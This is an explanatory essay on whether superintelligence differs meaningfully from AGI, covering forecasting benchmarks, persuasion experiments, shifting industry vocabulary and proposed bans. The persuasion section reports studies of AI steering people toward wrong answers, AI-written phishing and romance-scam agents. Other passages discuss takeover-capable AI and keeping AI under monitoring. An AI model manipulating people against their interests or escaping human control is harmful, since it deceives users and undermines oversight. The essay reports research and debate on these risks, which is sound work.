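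Amodei thinks approval should arguably have taken about two months, and that a typical drug could take about a year from start to finish, with a great many in development at once. This is plausible for drugs with large, quick effects. But a one-year timeline for a drug that prevents dementia 20 years later would require a trusted substitute for waiting, which would itself take years to validate.

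### Chollet's argument about surroundings

François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, went further than Kelly in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, other people, and tools such as writing and computers, and does not reside mainly in the brain. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had a small vocabulary, no books and few intellectual challenges, and could have achieved little of what the same brain could do today. People with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world or solve a proportionate share of its problems. Chollet concluded that our surroundings, rather than our brains, limit what we achieve, and that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person.

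Much of Yudkowsky's reply, published by MIRI (2017), the institute where he works, rests on the comparison with chimpanzees that he and Soares later made. He argues that a chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its body and surroundings, so anyone who claims that extra intelligence brings little extra power has to explain why it brought humans so much.

Yudkowsky also rejects the evidence from people with high IQs. Einstein's brain was not 100 times the size of other people's, nor did it run 10,000 times faster, so his life is weak evidence of what such a brain could do. Every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but it may not need much. AlphaGo Zero needed three days of practice to surpass everything people had learned about Go.

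Even among very able people, greater ability seems to lead to greater achievement. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth tested American children at about 13 and followed them for decades. Among those in the top 1% for mathematics, the higher scorers went on to publish more research and hold more patents. Family background and better schools may explain part of the difference, and the range of human ability is small compared with the gap between people and an ASI.

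Chollet is right that a brain alone achieves little. People had brains of modern size for hundreds of thousands of years before they had science, so most of what they can do now comes from accumulated knowledge and tools. But an AI would start with both. Go is also a poor model of the wider world, since AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games entirely on a computer.

Yudkowsky accepts that surroundings can limit progress. He suggests that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster but they could use only ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times faster. His disagreement with Chollet is partly about size, since a 50-fold speedup shows a severe bottleneck when compared with the researchers' thinking speed but would still be revolutionary compared with the current pace of progress.

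### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people have always gained it through technology. They consider AI normal in the way electricity is, and think it may transform the world, but over decades and under human control.

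Better AI changes little until people build products with it and reorganise their work around those products. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign whole buildings and production lines. Learning from experience can also be slow. Self-driving cars improve through the same kind of loop as AlphaZero, in which better performance brings better data. But they took more than two decades to develop, because mistakes on the road can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on knowledge that requires experiments on people or economies, because societies will not allow an AI to run unlimited experiments of this kind.

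Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that this is true by definition, because any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the team. Garry Kasparov promoted chess teams of people and computers for years, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people now add little in chess, but they blame human slowness, which they think matters in few other tasks. Their critic answers that AI also overtook people at predicting protein structures and proving theorems, where speed was not the problem.

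Unlike most arguments about superintelligence, "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a testable prediction. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the "irreducible error" in both tasks, meaning the mistakes that remain because the world is partly random.

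Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability p and someone forecasts q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Even a perfect forecaster can't eliminate the error that comes from chance. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. Someone who says 60% has an expected Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, has an expected score of 0.21. If human experts are usually this close, even infinite intelligence would barely improve on their forecasts.

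However, p depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who had seen a reliable private poll might correctly put the same candidate's chance at 95%, which lowers the irreducible part to under 0.05. An AI that found more relevant evidence could therefore forecast better than an expert who reasoned perfectly from less.

### AI against the best human forecasters

In 2025 experts disagreed widely about when AI would match the best forecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), report that the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were closer to Cowen. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a February 2026 survey, their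 median prediction was that AI would beat them on the benchmark ForecastBench by 2028.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Some are about data series, such as share prices, where AI has an advantage because it can look up many past cases. Others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events. Superforecasters were still clearly ahead on these market questions in early 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives their score as 80.3, against 75.8 for the best AI. Always answering 50% would score 50, and perfect foresight would score 100.

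By July, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The best one, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

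Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do now, which weakens the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that AI is being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also admits that its estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

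The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same new questions to AI systems and ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) give the scores of a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
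|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individuals were still human. In the summer, professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone separately, and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Bots did better in an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, where they held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports those standings. He had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best forecasters, and has changed his mind. (He also works with an AI forecasting company.)

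Claims that AI is already far better rest on weaker evidence. Some come from backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. *AI Forecasting in 2026* questions their reliability because information about the outcome can leak into the test. In one backtest of 177 questions, the model beat the human crowd only after a statistical adjustment to its forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952.

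In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If 57,000 people each staked $35 on fair bets until they either lost it all or reached $2 million, about one would succeed by luck. Nobody knows how many traders have tried something similar, and those who lost money have less reason to talk about it.

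Parity could mean that people and AI are both close to the irreducible error, or that AI is passing the human level as it continues to improve. There are some signs of a plateau. The bot team improved by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then by only one point, but the remaining gap was so small that the slowdown is weak evidence about what comes next. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested could be shown to beat the market price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. We would expect this if those two had little room left to improve, but market prices would be hard to beat in any case because they already combine many people's information, possibly including other AI forecasts.

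Few of these questions are about the kind of event Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Metaculus, for instance, asked how many cars Tesla would deliver. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by political experts with those of three AI companies, but it has expert forecasts for only six main events, too few to show who is better. So far the prediction has not been refuted, because nobody has shown that AI meaningfully outperforms a good human team, but the large lead humans had when Narayanan and Kapoor made it has disappeared.

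### Whether AI can talk people into acting against their interests

In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took an online quiz that paid them for correct answers, while a persuader in a chat window tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The persuader was either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. When the suggested answer was wrong, people followed the model 46% of the time and the human persuaders 35% of the time. When the suggested answer was right, the rates were 89% and 85%.

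Following a wrong suggestion cost people money, so this counts as persuasion against their interests. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders were not experts. The model's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was more persuasive than people only when it argued for the right answer.

Fraud is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor meant. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails to 101 volunteers, who clicked the link in 54% of the emails written by AI, 54% of those written by human experts, and 12% of ordinary spam emails. In a small week-long study of romance-scam conversations, Gilad Gressel and colleagues found that 46% of people did what an AI agent asked, compared with 18% for human operators. Neither study could ethically test whether people would give up their savings.

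In political persuasion, larger models seem to bring smaller and smaller gains. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested single messages from 24 models on about 26,000 people and found that the largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the difference came from writing coherently and staying on the subject, which the larger models already did almost perfectly. The ceiling this suggests may apply only to single short messages. In a later experiment, in which nearly 77,000 people had conversations with models, Hackenburg's team found that training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and they also made more false ones.

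Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion therefore looks weaker than their prediction about forecasting, at least when little is at stake. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats the persuasion prediction as already failing, citing suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those deaths show how serious the harm can be, but not whether chatbots are more persuasive than people. Even if the prediction is correct, an AI only as persuasive as a good con artist could do far more damage than a human one by talking to a million people at once.

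### Where the two sides disagree

In August 2026 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticized "intelligence denialism", his term for the belief that being smarter stops mattering much above some level, or that minds cannot get much better than a clever human's. He argues that an AI that combined every human mental skill, and worked faster and more cheaply, would outdo everyone, even if some person already had each of its abilities. He finds it hard to see how such an AI could fail to surpass the best human persuader, since it could study a listener's every reaction. He adds that if people trusted only a human face, the AI could speak through someone wearing an earpiece.

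The journalist Timothy B. Lee does not think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. Mowshowitz agrees, and accepts that some things will always take time in the real world, but he objects when people conclude that an AI with limits must be a fairly ordinary technology. That conclusion makes the same mistake about results that people make about intelligence when they assume that a finite ceiling must be near.

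The main disagreement is over which obstacles greater intelligence could overcome. The policy analyst Dean Ball said that even a superhumanly persuasive AI could not get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles in under ten years, for less than $50 billion, with existing construction methods. Mowshowitz thinks a sufficiently persuasive AI could, although it would more or less have to take over California's government to do it. Engineers already know how to build such railways, so the dispute is about the state's laws and politics, which Ball treats as fixed and Mowshowitz treats as decisions that people could be talked into changing. Experiments with quizzes and phishing emails are far from settling which view is right.

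Cost can also keep greater intelligence from producing greater results. Physicists at CERN have turned lead into gold, making about 29 trillionths of a gram over several years, but buying gold is still far cheaper. An online post argued that no AI output, however good, can turn lead into gold, and the futurist Ramez Naam called the post "overall correct". The post was wrong about what is possible, but anyone claiming that an ASI could do something useful has to show that the ASI could also make it affordable.

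Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Mowshowitz about whether greater capability has to turn into greater power. They think people can prevent this by monitoring AI systems and limiting what the systems can do, and that businesses will want to, because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo's cautious approach succeeded and its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. Mowshowitz instead expects competition to shift resources to whoever hands over the most decisions to AI. The answer may vary by industry. A car crash is obvious and brings in a regulator, but a hedge fund that lets an AI make all its trades may attract no attention until it loses money.

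## Whether superintelligence is discussed less than AGI, and why

Some people who work on AI policy think superintelligence gets too little attention. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that America was in two AI races with China, one for economic and military advantage and the other towards superintelligence. Beall said the second race "gets less attention" because it is unprecedented and harder to grasp.

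Beall was comparing superintelligence with ordinary competition over AI, not with AGI. The available figures don't settle whether people also discuss superintelligence less than AGI.

### What the counts measure

Nobody seems to have published a good count of how often people discuss each idea. The existing figures are mostly word counts, which usually cover only one of the two terms and include many unrelated uses.

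Nerlich (2024), who studies the language of science, traced the word "superintelligence" through several databases in a blog post. In Google's collection of digitised books, the word was rare until about 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, and then became much more common, though some of the later mentions may just be references to that title. Its use in news articles in the Nexis database first increased at about the same time, then rose almost vertically around 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google searches for the word peaked in 2020 because of a film called *Superintelligence*. Nerlich did not count "AGI", so her figures show that "superintelligence" has become more common, but not whether it is more or less common than "AGI".

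Counting searches for "AGI" is no easier, because in the United States it also stands for adjusted gross income, a figure on personal tax returns. A simple count would therefore include searches about taxes.

Searches for "super intelligence" have also become harder to interpret, because by October 2026 President Trump was using the phrase as a new name for all AI. Cawley (2026), in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*, reported that American searches for it had tripled. The CNN analyst Harry Enten found that people in all 50 states still searched more for "artificial intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches*. That comparison is between two names for AI, so it doesn't measure interest in ASI.

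Company filings suggest that businesses rarely discuss even AGI. KIRO 7's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) reports that the investment website The Motley Fool found 29 companies that had used AGI language in filings to the US securities regulator since 2023. Thousands of companies file such documents.

In Britain, the House of Lords took up superintelligence three times in nine days at the start of 2026. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a question on 26 January, and Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records, has a full debate from 29 January and a further item from 3 February. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, reports that it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little over a year and that its work led to two Lords debates. Lord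 Hunt, who opened the 29 January debate, thanked it for its support. The records therefore reflect ControlAI's lobbying as well as the members' interest.

*What Washington Says About AGI* describes a survey in which one AI model looked up the public statements of every member of the US Congress and another scored how seriously each member took AGI. Few had said anything that took it seriously. The survey did not score superintelligence separately, and its author warns that this kind of scoring is subjective and noisy.

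AGI was probably the more common term among companies and investors until 2025, because it was the companies' stated goal. There is no proof that superintelligence is discussed less than AGI in politics, in the news or among the general public. A better test would have people read a sample of articles and speeches from each year and record which idea each discussed, whatever words it used.

### How AGI became a company goal

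"Superintelligence" reached newspapers long before "AGI" did. The earliest use Nerlich found in Nexis is from a 1977 review of an Algis Budrys science-fiction novel in which a journalist secretly influences world events with an AI's help. A 1981 article predicted that people would someday have to decide whether to build extremely intelligent machines.

The 1997 article that first used "artificial general intelligence" was largely forgotten. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces the term's return to the early 2000s, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was working on a book about systems that could solve many kinds of problem, unlike the single-purpose programs of the time. He thought of calling them "real AI" or "strong AI". Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence", unaware that anyone had used it before. When Legg and two partners founded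 DeepMind in 2010, he put the phrase on the front page of its business plan. OpenAI also adopted AGI as its goal in 2015.

A company was already pursuing AGI when Bostrom's book made superintelligence widely known in 2014. Bostrom wrote about what might go wrong if machines greatly surpassed people, which was harder to build a business plan around than AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that AI companies first used "AGI" as shorthand for machines that would rival and eventually surpass people, and later made it central to their marketing.

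AGI also came to have large financial consequences, whatever it meant scientifically. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling any technology OpenAI developed short of AGI. Kahn recounts that the companies' 2023 contract reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas".

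### The change of vocabulary in 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by August he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". *Even the AI companies are tired of talking about AGI*, an article from The Verge, quotes Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissing claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and Amodei saying he had always thought of AGI as a marketing term. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that the difficulty of building AGI varied "by factors of a trillion" depending on the definition.

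Several companies introduced names of their own:

| Company | Name | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | AI that helps each user pursue their own goals |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Very advanced AI that works on particular problems in people's service, with limited autonomy |
| Amazon | Useful general intelligence | Practical AI that carries out tasks for customers |
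| Anthropic | Powerful AI | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person |

"Powerful AI" sounds like the most modest of these names, but it has one of the most ambitious descriptions. Meta's term includes the word "superintelligence", but the company promises, among other things, that it will help people become better friends. Yet the Guardian article *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also said superintelligence was "now in sight".

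Goldman links the retreat from AGI to the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, which made earlier promises look inflated. This can't be the whole explanation, because Altman had turned to superintelligence seven months earlier and Meta had changed its language in July. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, instead cites the dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft, in which claiming to be close to AGI could affect who controlled the technology. According to The Verge, the public had also come to associate AGI with disaster, so companies wanted gentler names. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, accused Altman of playing down the term to avoid regulation.

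These motives are compatible, and the evidence for each is mostly timing. The change was incomplete. Siegler noticed that Altman went back to "AGI" after a while. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, but he was answering a question about whether AI could build a company worth $1 billion, even briefly. He put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

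### Superintelligence enters politics

While executives were weakening the meaning of "superintelligence", campaigners were using the word in its strong sense. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. A speaker in the Lords said that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

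The Lords then debated an international moratorium in January. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding regulation the only hope. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not agree while Trump was president. Lord Stevenson wanted the government to confirm that it had no plan to suppress ASI.

US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The same month, former British minister Darren Jones asked for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Even Altman wrote that people should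 not give up control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement should limit AI progress, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026).

Researchers at the companies have also given ASI more attention. Genewein and colleagues note that in about ten years AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a target for the coming decade, and they devote most of their report to what might follow it. They doubt that AGI will bring a single great change, and think a series of changes, as AI keeps improving, may be more likely.

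The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used neither term in his published appeal of 30 November 2026 for humans to keep control of AI. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves, which he called recursive self-improvement and a "dangerous tipping point". He wanted countries to agree on four safeguards:

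- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers report risks and incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The process that worried Burnham is one of the main ways AI might become superintelligent, but a search for "AGI" or "superintelligence" would not find his appeal.

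### Why people may still prefer to talk about AGI

AGI may be discussed more because it is nearer. In the January debate, the engineer Lord Tarassenko expected the next generation of leading models to reach it, while experts disagreed widely about when superintelligence would come. A company can also tell investors what AGI would be worth, because a system that does ordinary jobs has an obvious market. If nearness is the reason, discussion should shift to superintelligence as AGI approaches. The events of 2025 and 2026 fit that prediction, although the companies had other reasons to change their language.

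For most practical decisions, AGI may also be enough. Mowshowitz sorts people's beliefs into three "pills", a slang word for ideas that someone has come to accept:

1. AI can really do what it already does.
2. It will soon be able to do much more.
3. Within our natural lifetimes, it will do almost everything better than people.

He accepts all three, but argued in August 2026 that the second is enough to justify most policies under serious discussion, such as safety testing, more research on controlling AI, disclosure rules and enforcement of export controls. The third matters for measures with serious drawbacks, such as an international pause in developing the most advanced AI.

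Burnham's safeguards support this. Someone who thinks AI will never get far beyond human ability could still want developers to report incidents. Sanders's bill, which came a month after Mowshowitz wrote, is an exception. A permanent ban on superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence is possible, so supporters of the ban have to argue about superintelligence directly.

Another reason is tactical. Mowshowitz thinks it rather likely that a very advanced AI could do things nobody has imagined. It might even order materials from a biology laboratory and use them to make tiny machines that copy themselves. But he has mostly stopped mentioning such possibilities, because critics attack the most extreme claim and then use it to dismiss every other risk. Such claims are also harder to defend, and he doesn't need them, because he thinks AIs with only human skills would be dangerous enough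 if they worked faster than people and in huge numbers.

If others do the same, the public discussion understates how many people take the more extreme possibilities seriously. But this is one writer's account of his own choices, and ControlAI has done the opposite. It says it tells lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words". Blunt claims evidently don't put everyone off, since more than 110 lawmakers in Britain have joined its campaign to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security.

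Finally, some people discuss only AGI because they assume that superintelligence would follow almost at once, so preparing for one would mean preparing for both. Most of the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed thought such a quick jump unlikely. More recent forecasts often predict a shorter gap, which makes the assumption easier to understand, but it is still a forecast and not part of the definition of AGI.

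### Critics who think there is too much talk

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes the opposite complaint. After hearing a 2025 interview with Yudkowsky about the dangers of superintelligence, Newport objected that Yudkowsky never explained how anyone would build it. He imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The audience would first want to know why the speaker expected anyone to clone one.

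Newport also has a theory of how this kind of discussion became common. In the early 2000s, groups interested in rational thinking began to study disasters that could end human life. They reasoned that even a very unlikely disaster deserves attention if it would be bad enough, and rogue AI became one of their main subjects. For years they asked what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, but after ChatGPT appeared, many of them began to assume that someone would. Newport thinks they had no new evidence for this change, only a feeling that anything was now possible.

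A reader who researches the safety of superintelligence and, like Newport, doubts that language models will lead to it, replied in detail. The reader argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, and the sceptics among them merely thought it would take 15 years instead of five, conferences should certainly discuss fences. The reader added that people often plan for uncertain events decades away, as with pensions and climate change. Another reader had less faith in expert forecasts, pointing out that fusion power has always been forecast to be 15 years away.

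The reply is right that preparing for something doesn't require proof that it will happen. But Newport can reasonably ask for a mechanism, and "a slightly smarter AI will build an even smarter one" is only the beginning of an answer. His own evidence is now out of date. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything more advanced than simple demonstrations, but within about a year AI was writing most of the code at leading AI companies.

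In a December 2025 essay for *Noema*, James O'Sullivan attributes the spread of superintelligence talk to money. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his argument that a well-resourced movement has used its money to gain the subject access to power, even though experts do not broadly agree that it is the most urgent problem. ControlAI's success in the House of Lords shows that organised campaigning matters. But the fact that people are campaigning has no bearing on whether they are right, since people also organise campaigns about real dangers.

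Newport and O'Sullivan both object that people talk about superintelligence too much, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that hardly anyone does. Beall and his critics may be listening to different groups. The subject could come up constantly among AI researchers in California and still be new to most members of Congress.

### Why "AGI" may have stopped being useful

The strongest reason to talk about superintelligence instead is that "AGI" is vague. The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. The differences between these ideas didn't matter when AI was far from all of them. In the early 2000s, a program that filtered spam could do nothing else, so "AGI" was a clear enough term for something much more general.

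Toner argues that by 2026 AI had met some people's definitions of AGI and was far short of others'. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. If AI had improved evenly, as a child does on the way to adulthood, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are uneven, years could pass between meeting one definition and meeting another.

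Toner thinks people have used "AGI" for two separate purposes, and suggests a replacement for each. Those who use it to mean a point when the world will change should name the event that would cause the change. One such event is AI taking over all AI research, which might start an intelligence explosion. Another is AI no longer needing people, even for energy or chips. Those who mean that AI could still become much more capable can say "superintelligence", which is also vague but is far enough beyond today's systems to indicate a direction.

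Even then, she prefers a vivid example to either word. Someone who expects AI to transform the world could say that civilisation's energy output will grow tenfold every year. A listener can disagree with that, whereas two people can agree that "AGI is coming" and expect completely different things.

### How "superintelligence" is losing its meaning too

Toner's defence of the term "superintelligence" depends on AI still being far from it, which may not remain true. Some AI systems already beat every human at particular tasks, and people have started to apply the word to them. Goldman quotes Daniel Saks, an AI executive who expects the future to belong to many separate systems, each superhuman in one field. Fortune calls such systems domain-specific "superintelligences". Lord Tarassenko described AlphaFold as "narrow ASI". By that standard, chess engines have been narrow superintelligences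 for decades.

Trump's usage goes further by dropping any reference to how capable a system is. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* objects that the new label doesn't make today's AI superintelligent. The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) calls the change a way to distract people from the human problems with AI. If Trump's usage catches on, "a ban on super intelligence" could mean a ban on any AI, including spam filters.

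One online post proposed that people stop defending a precise meaning of "superintelligence" and use "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is overwhelmingly smarter than humanity as a whole. It argued that people will always want a simple word for the systems they are using, so anyone who wants to protect a precise idea should give it a name too clumsy for casual conversation. AI that is somewhat smarter than any person and stays under human control would be called "moderate" superintelligence.

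One reader objected that whether an AI could overwhelm us depends on our defences as well as its intelligence. An AI no smarter than a gifted person might seize power if the world were badly prepared, while a much smarter one might fail against good defences. Someone worried about takeover could say "takeover-capable AI" instead. Another reader asked why anyone would give up plain "superintelligence" so quickly when it already had an established meaning. A third agreed that the established meaning was the right one, since Superman isn't just slightly stronger than the strongest human, but thought marketing was steadily taking over the word and a separate term was needed.

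Unlike the old word, the new phrase distinguishes between being better than any individual and being better than everyone together. But the threshold for "overwhelming" is no more exact than the one for "super", and a company seeking publicity could adopt the new phrase just as easily. A stated comparison, such as Genewein and colleagues' tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, is harder to use loosely.

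### What goes wrong when the two ideas merge

At the hearing where Beall spoke, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He called that army "a form of" AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention (US House of Representatives, 2025). An AI about as capable as a typical person could not conquer the world on its own. People who find this description of AGI absurd may also dismiss its more ordinary risks, such as lost jobs and automated cyberattacks.

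Merging AGI and superintelligence also lets people answer a question about one with a statement about the other. In December 2025 Lord Robathan asked the British government how it assessed the risks of artificial superintelligence (ASI). According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister replied that there was uncertainty around both AGI and ASI and that the government must take the possibility of their development seriously. The reply left unclear whether ministers expected AI to surpass people or only to match them.

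The same confusion leads people to misread evidence. GPT-5's weak reception made some people doubt that superintelligence was possible, when at most it showed that AGI might take longer than the companies had promised. Conversely, Huang's claim about AGI could make superintelligence seem imminent, but a program that briefly ran a billion-dollar business might still be unable to do most other things.

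The distinction matters most in law. Sanders defined superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human" that could operate independently beyond our control. On the day he announced his bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, Astra, might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Anyone who treats the two terms as equivalent would read the bill as banning a product that had just gone on sale. Even if the terms are kept separate, a court would have to decide whether an AI that outperforms every mathematician but cannot learn a new job is "smarter than any human."

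Distinguishing AGI from ASI can lead to different policies, as Tarassenko showed in the Lords. He thought a moratorium on ASI would be unenforceable and wanted a commission to study its ethics. He thought AGI was much closer and wanted the government to start consulting on its regulation immediately, including on whether to give the AI Security Institute a legal power to make companies open their models for testing.
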